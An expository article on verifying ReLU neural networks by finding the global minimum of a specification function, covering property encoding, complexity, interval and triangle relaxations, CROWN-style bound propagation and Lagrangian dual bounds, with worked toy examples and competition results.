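# Neural network verification as global minimisation, and the minimum as a safety margin

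## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given region. The condition might be that no small change to a photograph alters the label an image classifier gives it, or that a controller's output never exceeds some limit. Unlike testing, verification covers inputs that nobody has tried. The field borrows from formal methods, the study of how to prove properties of ordinary programs. Researchers have compared their verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020.

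Many of these questions can be answered by finding the lowest value that a suitably defined quantity takes over the region. Researchers disagree about how much a verifier, the program that does the proving, needs to establish about that value.

### A network as a set of linear pieces

A feedforward network is a chain of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. Layer i multiplies its input, a list of numbers zᵢ₋₁, by a matrix of weights Wᵢ, adds a list of constants bᵢ, and applies a simple non-linear function σ, called the activation function. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write this as zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). In verification work, σ is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

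Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with two inputs and three ReLUs that computes the larger of its inputs:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms together always equal x₂, and the first adds the difference whenever x₁ is larger.

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so it is linear (up to an added constant) over all the inputs that share one pattern of states. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that those inputs form a convex region. The graph of a ReLU network is therefore a surface of flat facets that meet at creases. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns. For the same number of parameters, a deep fully connected network can have exponentially more facets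 than a shallow one, a result that *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) attributes to Pascanu and colleagues.

### The verification question

In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) ask whether the output f(x) of a network f satisfies a property P for every input x in a bounded domain C. An input in C whose output violates P is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the property.

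A second network of Bollig's shows what is at stake. It has the same shape as the first but less tidy weights:

0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

The network's output is 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it seems to approximate the larger input. Let C be the square in which both inputs lie between 0 and 100, and let P require the output to be within 1 of the larger input. All three trials easily satisfy P, but P does not hold throughout C because the output for (100, 0) is 107.9.

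This question can be answered entirely by hand. The three ReLUs produce only three activation patterns over this square, and each pattern covers a triangle. The error is linear on each triangle, so its extremes lie at the corners. The errors at the five corners are 0.07 at (0, 0), −0.21 at (0, 100), −0.69 at (100, 100), about −0.52 at (100, 8.85) and 7.9 at (100, 0), so the largest error anywhere in the square is 7.9. The counterexamples fill a sliver of about 3% of the square, where x₁ is large and x₂ is close to zero.

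Larger networks have too many patterns to enumerate this way. The networks in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) have 300 ReLUs each, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or roughly 10⁹⁰. The paper also proves that deciding such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Nobody can write down the property one would most like to prove about an image classifier. Bollig points out that a formal definition of which pictures show a dog would be incredibly hard to write, and that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore use a property they can define, called local robustness. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, the logit, and the classifier picks the class with the largest logit. For an image a with label y, let C be the set of all images whose pixel values each differ from a's by at most a small amount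 δ (many papers write ε). The classifier is locally robust at a if the logit of y is larger than every other logit for every image in C.

A proof of local robustness for one image does not carry over to another. Katz and colleagues checked five arbitrary inputs to one of their networks and found that three were robust at δ = 0.1, while the other two had counterexamples even at δ = 0.05. Robustness also does not make the label correct, since a classifier that labels every picture a dog is perfectly robust.

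Katz and colleagues also checked whether an output stays under a limit, using 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 or more. They proved this for 41 of the networks, which took 394,517 seconds, or about four and a half days, and ran out of time on the other four.

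### Why a failed search proves nothing

Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". This is true of neural networks partly because they have too many possible inputs to test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of small colour photographs, each made of 3,072 numbers, in which every number may move by 1/255, a single step of brightness. Even if each number can only go down one step, stay the same or go up one step, there are 3³⁰⁷² images to try, a number with 1,466 digits.

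Nobody searches blindly, of course. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts from some input in C and computes how the quantity of interest changes with each input number. It takes a small step in the direction that makes matters worse, moves the result back into C if it has left, and repeats. This often works very well. But Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, class it among the approximate methods, and a curve with one input is enough to see why:

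f(x) = 4 − x + 2·ReLU(x − 3) − 3·ReLU(x − 5) + 4·ReLU(x − 7), for x between 0 and 10

Suppose the property holds at x exactly when f(x) is positive. Adding a few layers to the network can put many properties in this form, and the extended network is then the specification function. In this example, f falls from 4 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 3, rises to 3 at x = 5, drops to −1 at x = 7 and ends at a value of 5. A descent that starts at x = 1 stops at x = 3, which is a local minimum because no nearby input gives a lower value. The global minimum, written f*, is the lowest value over the whole domain, here −1. The search misses it because the values of f near x = 3 don't show that f is lower elsewhere.

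The obvious remedy is to restart the search from many random points, and on this curve half of all starting points lead to the counterexample. In higher dimensions, a random start can be far less likely to reach one. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify ten chosen inputs each while classifying nearby inputs correctly. They then searched for these planted counterexamples with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks. The attacks found nothing in 206 of the 260 cases. In one network, where each input number could move by 0.5, the planted inputs were on average 0.00026 away from correctly classified ones. The researchers built these networks to defeat the search, so the experiment doesn't estimate how common hidden counterexamples are in ordinary networks. It does show that even a very thorough failed search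 doesn't prove that no counterexample exists.

### Bounds, and the answers a verifier gives

A search gives an upper bound on f*, because f* cannot exceed the value of f at any input in the domain. The search that stopped at x = 3 established that f* is at most 1, which does not determine whether the property holds. Evaluating f at x = 7 lowers the upper bound to −1 and shows that the property fails at that input.

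Proving that a property holds requires a lower bound, a number proven to be no greater than f*, and sampling cannot provide one, however many points are tried. A crude lower bound can be found by minimising each term of f separately and adding the results. Over the whole interval, −x is at least −10, −3·ReLU(x − 5) is at least −15 and the other two ReLU terms are at least 0, so f is at least 4 − 10 − 15 = −21. This bound is correct but very loose, because no single x makes all the terms that small.

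A loose bound can fail to prove a property that is true. If we raise the whole curve by 3, its minimum becomes 2 and the property holds everywhere, but the same calculation gives a bound of −18, which proves nothing. If we then split the interval at x = 5, the bound on the left half rises to 2, which proves the property there, while the right half needs more work. Branch and bound does this splitting systematically.

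A verifier can thus prove the property, find a counterexample, or reach no conclusion. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these outcomes as 1, −1 and 0. A verifier is sound if it reports a property as proven only when the property holds, so even a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if it settles every case given enough time, and incomplete if it may answer "unknown". The term-by-term calculation is sound and incomplete.

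Definitions of completeness vary. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it reports every true property as true. By that definition, a gradient search that reports "holds" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, though not sound.

A verifier can also give false proofs because a sound method has been implemented wrongly. Zhou and colleagues used planted counterexamples to find false proofs by three established verifiers. Two of them shared a library that handled one type of layer wrongly, an error its developers have since fixed. Szász and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the proofs concern a network computed in exact arithmetic, whereas real hardware rounds, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes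 out as 1. They used such differences to build networks that behave differently in use than in the proof, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

Results from the 2026 competition suggest how much completeness helps. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues also ran SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that tries a gradient search and then computes bounds without branching. It reported 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. The comparison is rough because the results cover 17 benchmarks for SuperSimple and 24 for α,β-CROWN, but SuperSimple's shortfall is much larger in proofs than in counterexamples.

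Verifiers also differ in what they report, reflecting four views of what is needed. The first is that a proven lower bound on the minimum is enough, because the property holds if that bound is above zero. The second is that a verifier needs to decide only the sign of the minimum, but should do so in every case. The competition awards points roughly on this basis. Strong and colleagues argue for computing the minimum itself, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how far a faulty camera image could turn a car's steering wheel. The fourth view is that safety calls for a different measure, either the distance from a given input to the nearest counterexample or the probability of encountering one.

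## Turning a property into one number to minimise

For the one-input curve in the previous section, the property held at x exactly when f(x) was positive. Properties of real networks rarely start out in this form. They are statements about outputs, such as "this score is at most 1,500" or "no other class scores higher than this one". *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) puts such statements into this form by adding layers to the end of the network. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), which describes an addition to the competition winner α,β-CROWN, still uses this form and treats verification as minimising f over the input domain.

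### One inequality

Let y be the list of outputs that the network computes for an input x. The simplest property is a linear inequality, c·y > b, where c is a list of weights (one per output), c·y is the weighted sum of the outputs, and b is a threshold. An extra linear layer with weights c and constant −b gives the network a single output,

f(x) = c·y − b

which is positive exactly when the inequality holds at x.

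Bunel and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs:

y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

At most one of the two ReLUs is non-zero for any input, so y is −|x₁ + x₂|. Its highest value is 0, along the diagonal x₁ = −x₂, and its lowest is −4, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2).

They set out to prove that y > −5. Here f = y + 5, so the global minimum f* is 1 and the property holds by a margin of 1. For y > −3, f = y + 3 and f* is −1, so the property fails, and (2, 2) is a counterexample. The inputs that violate it form two small triangles in opposite corners of the square, which together cover a sixteenth of its area. For y > −4, f* is exactly 0, a case treated separately below.

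All three versions of f have the same shape, because changing the threshold only moves the surface up or down. Adding a safety requirement to any property has the same effect. If c·y must exceed b by more than m, the new function is f − m and its minimum is f* − m, so the stricter property holds exactly when f* is greater than m. Once f* is known, we can therefore tell whether the property holds for any m.

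Bunel and colleagues used this to make test problems of adjustable difficulty. They trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then asked whether the "odd" score could ever exceed the "even" score by more than a chosen amount. By changing that amount, they could make the property true or false and control the margin by which it held or failed.

### "And", "or" and "not"

Most properties combine several inequalities. Suppose each has its own function, f₁, f₂ and so on, built as above. All of these numbers are positive exactly when the smallest is, and at least one is positive exactly when the largest is. So "and" becomes a minimum and "or" becomes a maximum:

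- "c₁·y > b₁ and c₂·y > b₂" becomes f = min(c₁·y − b₁, c₂·y − b₂)
- "c₁·y > b₁ or c₂·y > b₂" becomes f = max(c₁·y − b₁, c₂·y − b₂)

These can be nested to any depth. "Not" reverses the sign of f and turns a strict inequality into a non-strict one, since the negation of y > b is y ≤ b.

Bunel and colleagues build the maximum from max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image networks. A minimum is a maximum with the signs reversed before and after. For verifiers that accept only ReLUs, they give the formula

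max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l

where l is any number known to be no greater than b. The second ReLU is then always active and just passes b − l through. Bollig's formula in the previous section needs no such l but uses three ReLUs instead of two. Longer lists can be handled in pairs.

Consider a classifier with three classes and an image whose correct label is 0. Local robustness means that y₀ > y₁ and y₀ > y₂ for every image in the domain, so

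f = min(y₀ − y₁, y₀ − y₂)

If the scores for one image are 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5, the differences are 0.8 and 2.5, and f is 0.8. If a small change to the image moves the scores to 1.0, 0.4 and 1.3, the differences are 0.6 and −0.3. Now f is −0.3, and the classifier picks class 2.

To write f with ReLUs, we can use min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Here a − b is y₂ − y₁, which gives f = (y₀ − y₁) − ReLU(y₂ − y₁). The part in brackets has to get through the same layer of ReLUs unchanged, and a difference of two ReLUs does that:

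f = ReLU(y₀ − y₁) − ReLU(y₁ − y₀) − ReLU(y₂ − y₁)

The robustness question is now a question about the lowest output of a slightly larger ReLU network.

The same trick can carry the inputs forward to the last layer, so f can also compare outputs with inputs. For example, Bollig's rough approximation of the maximum had to stay within 1 of the larger input. If e is the error, the property holds when 1 − e and 1 + e are both at least zero, so f is the smaller of the two. The error ranged from −0.69 to 7.9, so the minimum f* is 1 − 7.9 = −6.9, at the input (100, 0).

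Katz and colleagues give ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks that together use all of these pieces. When an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise "strong right". The network gives the advisory with the lowest score, so the score for "strong right" must be below each of the other four, and f is a minimum of four differences. When an intruder is directly ahead and closing, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. At least one other score must be lower, so f is a maximum of four differences. Another property covers aircraft that are far apart vertically when the previous advisory was "weak left". The network may repeat that advisory or report "clear of conflict", so f is the larger of two minimums.

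### What one function gains

A verifier that handles only plain lists of inequalities has to split a compound property into separate searches. Robustness for ten classes, for example, takes nine, one for each class that might score higher than the correct one. Bunel and colleagues say the main advantage of their formulation is that a single procedure covers all such properties, but they don't claim that it makes any of them easier to prove.

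When a property joins several constraints with "and", we can minimise the function for each one separately and get the same result, because the lowest value of the minimum of several functions is the smallest of their separate lowest values. This is only less convenient. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) check each constraint separately in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*.

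Minimising the two halves of a property separately can give the wrong answer when they are joined by "or". Suppose a network returns its input, which lies between −1 and 1, and the property is "y > −0.5 or y < 0.5", where y is the output. Every number satisfies this property. But the first half fails at −1 and the second at 1, and their functions, y + 0.5 and 0.5 − y, each have a minimum of −0.5. The combined function is max(y + 0.5, 0.5 − y) = |y| + 0.5. Its minimum is 0.5, which is positive because the two halves never fail at the same input.

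### What the sign of the minimum proves

The step from f* to a verdict uses the standard theorem that a continuous function attains its minimum on a closed and bounded set. The function f is continuous because it is built from weighted sums, ReLUs, maximums and minimums, which are all continuous. The domain C is closed and bounded, so some input x* in C has f(x*) = f*.

If f* is positive, then f(x) ≥ f* > 0 for every x in C, so the property holds for all of C. If f* is negative, then f(x*) is negative, so x* is a counterexample. Once a minimiser finds x*, anyone can check the counterexample by running the network once.

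The domain has to be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. For example, the function f(x) = x for 0 < x ≤ 1 is positive everywhere but has no minimum, because it gets arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it. The boxes used in robustness questions include their boundaries, so they don't have this problem.

Bunel and colleagues observed in 2017 that verification needs only the sign of the minimum, not its exact value. They nevertheless called the minimum "a measure of satisfiability or unsatisfiability", and described a positive f* as the margin by which the property is satisfied. This margin is in the units of f, so multiplying c and b by ten would multiply it by ten without changing the network.

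Dvijotham and colleagues write a property as c·y + d ≤ 0 and seek the largest value of c·y + d over the domain, which they call the largest violation. Since c·y + d equals −f, their maximum is −f*, and they count the property as proven if this maximum is below zero. Their method computes an upper bound on the maximum, and negating that bound gives a lower bound on f*. Readers comparing papers need to check the sign convention, because a positive optimum means the property holds when minimising f but fails when maximising the violation.

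### When the minimum is exactly zero

If the minimum is zero, a property written as a non-strict inequality holds everywhere but with no margin, and one written as a strict inequality just fails. In the toy network, y reaches −4 at (2, 2), so y > −4 is false there, but y ≥ −4 is true on the whole square. Both properties have the same f and the same f*.

The 2017 version of Bunel and colleagues' work states properties as c·y ≥ b but counts an input as a counterexample if f ≤ 0, so an input where f is exactly zero both satisfies and refutes the property. The 2020 version uses c·y > b, which removes the conflict. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues state the property as f ≥ 0 and accept it when a lower bound on f is above zero. This test never accepts a false property, but it cannot prove a true one when the minimum of f is exactly zero.

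If a compound property mixes strict and non-strict inequalities, even the exact value of f may not determine whether the property holds. For example, the property "y₁ > 0 or y₂ ≥ 0" gives f = max(y₁, y₂), which is zero both at the output (0, −1), where the property fails, and at (−1, 0), where it holds.

The minimum f* can be exactly zero with real weights, because zero is the best possible result for some properties. Dvijotham and colleagues give the example of monotonicity. Fix a reference input r, and require that raising any of its numbers never lowers the network's output. Then f(x) is the output at x minus the output at r, minimised over all x that are at least r in every coordinate. That region includes r itself, where f(r) = 0, so f* can never be positive. A perfectly monotonic network has f* = 0, and a verifier that requires a positive lower bound will never prove the property. One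 fix is to allow the output to drop by a small amount s, which raises f* for such a network to s.

Rounding makes the boundary even harder to handle. When Bunel and colleagues used a general-purpose optimisation solver to find any solution with f ≤ 0, it stopped as soon as it found one with the value zero, and because of numerical error some of those solutions were not real counterexamples. When they set it to minimise f and stop only at a negative value, it solved every problem in their collision-detection set correctly.

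The organisers of the verification competition changed their rules in 2026 for a related reason. Earlier editions, Ladner and colleagues explain, accepted a counterexample that violated the property only within a numerical tolerance. When f* was slightly above zero, one tool could correctly prove the property while another got credit for a counterexample that narrowly failed to violate it. The organisers now recompute the outputs on a fixed software setup and check them without tolerance. A counterexample that misses by up to 0.0001 in the outputs still earns points, but it can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

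### Why the problem stays hard

Adding the property to the network takes only a few ReLUs per inequality, so it can't turn a hard problem into an easy one. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete by translating 3SAT, a puzzle from logic, into a question about a network.

A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause requires at least one of three terms to be true, where a term is a variable or its negation. The problem is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause, and no known method is fast on all formulas. In the translation to a network, each variable becomes an input, 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with terms p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 0 if all three terms are 0 and 1 if at least one is 1. The sum of these expressions is the number of satisfied clauses.

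But inputs can also be fractions. The clauses "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x" contradict each other, yet x = ½ gives both a score of 1. The network therefore needs a part that excludes fractions. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the part used in 2017 accepted every input between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues had already repaired this in a follow-up article. Sälzer and Lange instead use |x − ½|, which takes two ReLUs and equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1.

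They also prove that a single hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard. For a formula with n variables, their construction can be written as

f(x) = n/2 − Σ |xᵢ − ½| + Σ ReLU(1 − pⱼ − qⱼ − rⱼ)

where the first sum runs over the variables, the second runs over the clauses, and each input lies between 0 and 1. This f is never negative, since each |xᵢ − ½| is at most ½ and a ReLU is never below zero. It equals zero only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. So f* is zero if the formula has a solution and positive if it has none.

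For the two contradictory clauses, f* is ⅓, at x = ⅓ and x = ⅔. If we drop the second clause, f* falls to 0, at x = 1. A fast way to tell whether the minimum is zero or positive would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard even if every weight and constant in the network must be either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, though their construction needs more layers.

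NP-completeness also requires that a "yes" answer to the question "is there a counterexample?" have a short proof. The 2017 argument used the counterexample itself as the proof, but Sälzer and Lange point out that nothing in the argument rules out counterexamples with too many digits to write down. They instead use a list of the state of every ReLU. Given the states, the network is linear, and linear programming (minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities) can find a suitable input in polynomial time. It follows that whenever a counterexample exists, a reasonably short one does too, and that the problem is tractable for networks with a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs.

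*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) places the question "does the property hold for every input?" in the class co-NP, which means that a "no" answer has a short proof. Here, that proof is a single input that violates the property. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of "yes", so a verifier's evidence that no counterexample exists may be a very long record of cases.

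These results concern the worst case. Katz and colleagues themselves found that the search could ignore many of the ReLUs in their networks.

### Which properties fit

Bunel and colleagues' construction covers any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs joined by "and" and "or". Some requirements are easier to express through the domain than through f. For example, Dvijotham and colleagues consider attacks that can change at most k pixels, which restricts the inputs without changing f. One of the ACAS Xu properties concerns intruders far to the left or right, so its domain is two separate boxes. The verifier can minimise f over each box and take the smaller result as f*.

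Because f is a function of one input at a time, we can't use it to express how often a network errs. We can use it to express a property of pairs of inputs if we treat each pair as one long input. For example, to check monotonicity everywhere, and not just from one reference input, we can run two copies of the network on inputs x and x′ and restrict the domain to pairs in which x′ is at least x in every coordinate. Then f is the second output minus the first. Wurm also treats two copies as one large network, to compare outputs at nearby inputs.

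Until recently, such questions were awkward to state in VNN-LIB, the field's common file format, which the competition uses. VNN-LIB defines a property by describing its counterexamples. For the three-class robustness question, the file would specify the permitted images and then the condition "y₁ ≥ y₀ or y₂ ≥ y₀". A verifier either returns an input that meets this description or reports that none exists. This shows whether f ≤ 0 anywhere in the domain, but the format has no place for the value of f*.

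Version 1.0 of the format assumed one network with one input and one output, each of which could be a long list of numbers. It also had no precise grammar, and different tools came to accept incompatible variants. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a version that has a formal grammar and gives each query an exact mathematical meaning, and they used a proof assistant to check these definitions for consistency. A query can now involve several networks, networks with several inputs (such as an image and data about it) and outputs, and values from inside a network.

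A query can also declare that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights, as when a network is retrained or compressed. A verifier can then reuse results about one network for the other. Previously, researchers merged the networks into a single file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents this reuse, and that the merged file is not the one that runs in practice.

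The new format also requires each query to specify a number type. The type "real" allows the verifier to treat the network as if it computed in exact arithmetic, even though the result may then be wrong for the network as it actually runs. This doesn't solve the rounding problem raised by Szász and colleagues, but it makes the assumption explicit.

Roy and colleagues list non-linear arithmetic among the format's advanced features, and their grammar allows variables to be multiplied. Such constraints arise naturally in physical systems. For example, a car's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so the requirement that it can stop within the gap ahead is not a linear inequality. The sign argument still works, because products are continuous. But f is no longer piecewise linear, so ReLUs cannot reproduce it exactly, and fixing their states no longer leaves a linear program.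 Few questions have used the new features so far. In the 2026 competition, four of the 30 benchmarks, containing 200 of the 3,618 questions, existed only in version 2.0.

Some tools carry out this rewriting literally. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes DNNF, by David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matt Dwyer, which converts properties into robustness problems so that standard attacks can search for counterexamples. DNNF can handle direct relations between inputs and outputs, but it never proves that a property holds. Shriver's newer tool, Agate, entered the 2026 competition. It merges the network and the whole property into a single model instead of producing several subproblems as DNNF does. It then runs an attack and a branch-and-bound search on that model in parallel.

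Agate came last of the 13 entrants. Shriver attributes this partly to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples Agate reported, so the ranking is weak evidence about the approach itself. At the time, Agate also could not read strict inequalities.

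## The view that a proven lower bound is enough

A verifier can prove a property without knowing the minimum f*. If it can show that f never falls below 0.01, the property holds whether f* is 0.02 or 200. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue for this approach on the grounds that a sound lower bound is easier to get than the exact minimum. Tightening a bound that is already positive would not change the verdict.

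### Interval arithmetic

The proven lower bound that takes the least computation comes from interval arithmetic. This method starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every quantity in the network, one layer at a time. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the low end of each range that has a positive weight and the high end of each range that has a negative weight. It does the opposite to find the highest value. A ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

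In the toy network from the previous section, both inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the property is y > −5. The inputs of its two ReLUs are t₁ = x₁ + x₂ and t₂ = −x₁ − x₂, and their outputs are v₁ and v₂, so y = −v₁ − v₂. Both t₁ and t₂ range from −4 to 4, so v₁ and v₂ range from 0 to 4, and y is at least −8. Since f = y + 5, this gives f ≥ −3, which doesn't show whether the property holds.

Interval arithmetic misses the true minimum of 1 because it treats v₁ and v₂ as unrelated. They cannot both be 4, since v₁ = 4 requires x₁ + x₂ = 4 and v₂ = 4 requires x₁ + x₂ = −4.

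### The triangle relaxation

Tracking how each ReLU's output depends on its input gives a tighter bound. Let t be a ReLU's input, v its output, and l and u proven lower and upper limits on t. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and v = t. If u ≤ 0, v is always 0. Only the undecided ReLUs, those with l < 0 < u, need a relaxation.

Two inequalities follow directly from the definition of v as the larger of 0 and t:

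v ≥ 0 and v ≥ t

The third limits v from above. The graph of a ReLU bends upwards, so between any two of its points it lies on or below the straight line that joins them. The end points here are (l, 0) and (u, u), and the line through them has slope u/(u − l), so

v ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

The three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Bunel and colleagues trace this relaxation to Planet, a 2017 verifier. Once a triangle replaces each undecided ReLU, minimising f is a linear program.

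In the toy network, l = −4 and u = 4 for both ReLUs, so the third inequality gives

v₁ ≤ t₁/2 + 2 and v₂ ≤ t₂/2 + 2

Since t₂ = −t₁, adding the two upper bounds gives v₁ + v₂ ≤ 4. Hence y ≥ −4 and f ≥ 1, which proves the property. The bound is exact because y = −4 at (2, 2), so the −3 that Bunel and colleagues print as the refined lower bound on y must be a slip. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, used the cruder limit v ≤ u instead of the sloping line, which on this network gives y ≥ −8 again.

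Although the bound is exact, the relaxed problem allows v₁ = v₂ = 2 at the input (0, 0), where both ReLUs actually output 0. An input that minimises the relaxed problem therefore need not minimise f.

### Carrying linear bounds back to the input

Solving linear programs becomes slow on large networks, particularly if the verifier solves one to find each end of each ReLU's range. Linear bound propagation, the idea behind CROWN, needs no solver. It replaces each undecided ReLU with a single straight line and works backwards from the output.

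The method starts by writing f as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs. To bound f from below, it replaces each output v with an upper bound if its weight is negative and a lower bound if its weight is positive. The sloping side of the triangle gives the upper bound. The lower bound can be αt for any slope α between 0 and 1, because αt is at most t when t is positive and at most 0 when t is negative. After these replacements, f is at least some linear function of the ReLU inputs. These inputs are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the method can repeat this step until only the network's inputs remain.

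Minimising a linear function over a box takes no search, because the minimum is where each input with a positive coefficient has its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient has its highest. In the toy network, both weights are negative, so one backward pass gives y ≥ −(t₁/2 + 2) − (t₂/2 + 2) = −4, the same bound as the linear program.

The slopes did not matter there, but they do for the one-input curve from the first section:

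f(x) = 4 − x + 2·ReLU(x − 3) − 3·ReLU(x − 5) + 4·ReLU(x − 7), for x between 0 and 10

Its minimum is −1, and bounding each term separately gave −21. For the middle ReLU, l = −5 and u = 5, so its upper line is x/2. With slopes α and β for the other two,

f(x) ≥ 4 − x + 2α(x − 3) − 3x/2 + 4β(x − 7)

The bound is −21 if both slopes are 0, which is no better than before, and −30 if both are 1. A simple rule sets the slope to 1 if the ReLU's range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. Here the rule sets α = 1 and β = 0, which gives −7. The best choice is α = 1 and β = 1/8, for which the right-hand side is −5.5 at every x.

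All four numbers are valid lower bounds, so a verifier can adjust the slopes freely without risking a false proof. Xu and colleagues tune them by gradient steps, a method now called α-CROWN. If the ranges of the ReLU inputs stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with triangles. But in a deep network, the ranges in later layers also come from bound propagation, so better slopes in early layers can narrow those ranges and shrink the later triangles. A linear program cannot do this, because treating l and u as unknowns would make the problem non-linear. Tuned slopes can therefore give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses quickly computed ranges.

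Bound propagation also suits graphics processors. Xu and colleagues report that their bounds take a tenth to a hundredth as long to compute as those from a linear program. They compared two branch-and-bound verifiers that chose splits by similar rules, one using their bounds and the other using linear programs. On the deepest of three image classifiers, their bounds cut the average time per question from 2,855 seconds to 82, and the share of questions unsolved after an hour from 54% to 1.6%. Some of that gain comes from the hardware and from handling many parts of the problem at once.

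A bound can also be useful when it doesn't settle whether a property holds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds to draw a box around every state that a controlled system could reach in one step. A slightly oversized box is still safe to plan with because it contains all of those states.

### Any multipliers will do

Dvijotham and colleagues derive a lower bound differently, and their method shows especially clearly why a verifier need not finish optimising. They treat the equations that define the network as constraints, then penalise violations instead of enforcing the constraints.

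Let tᵢ be the inputs to layer i's activation functions σ and vᵢ their outputs, with v₀ = x. Write f as c·vₙ + d, where vₙ is the last layer's output. Turned round from their maximisation to match the convention here, the Lagrangian is

L = c·vₙ + d + Σ μᵢ·(tᵢ − Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ − bᵢ) + Σ λᵢ·(vᵢ − σ(tᵢ))

The lists μᵢ and λᵢ contain the multipliers, which may be any numbers, positive or negative. The next step is to minimise L over all values of x, tᵢ and vᵢ within their known ranges, whether or not they satisfy the network's equations.

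The result never exceeds f*. When the network runs on an input x* at which f is lowest, the values it produces satisfy every equation, so every bracket is zero and L equals f*. Those values are among the candidates in the minimisation, so the minimum of L is at most f*. This argument, called weak duality, holds for any multipliers. The minimisation is also easy, because L splits into separate terms that each contain one tᵢ, one vᵢ or the input.

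In the toy network, the ReLU outputs go straight into f, so we can substitute them and attach multipliers only to the two weighted sums:

L = 5 − ReLU(t₁) − ReLU(t₂) + μ₁(t₁ − x₁ − x₂) + μ₂(t₂ + x₁ + x₂)

If both multipliers have the same value μ, the terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel. What remains is 5 plus two copies of μt − ReLU(t), with t between −4 and 4. That expression is lowest at one of the two ends, so

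f* ≥ 5 + 2·min(−4μ, 4μ − 4)

With μ = 0, the bound is −3, the same as from interval arithmetic. It rises to −1 at μ = 0.25, to 0.2 at μ = 0.4 and to 1, the exact minimum, at μ = 0.5. A bad choice such as μ = 2 gives −11, which is still a valid lower bound but too low to prove the property. Any μ between 3/8 and 5/8 proves it, so a verifier that reaches μ = 0.4 can stop.

The search for good multipliers cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the best value, because the bound is a concave function of the multipliers. For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues prove that the best value equals the bound from the triangle relaxation, which is why the bound in the toy example reaches 1.

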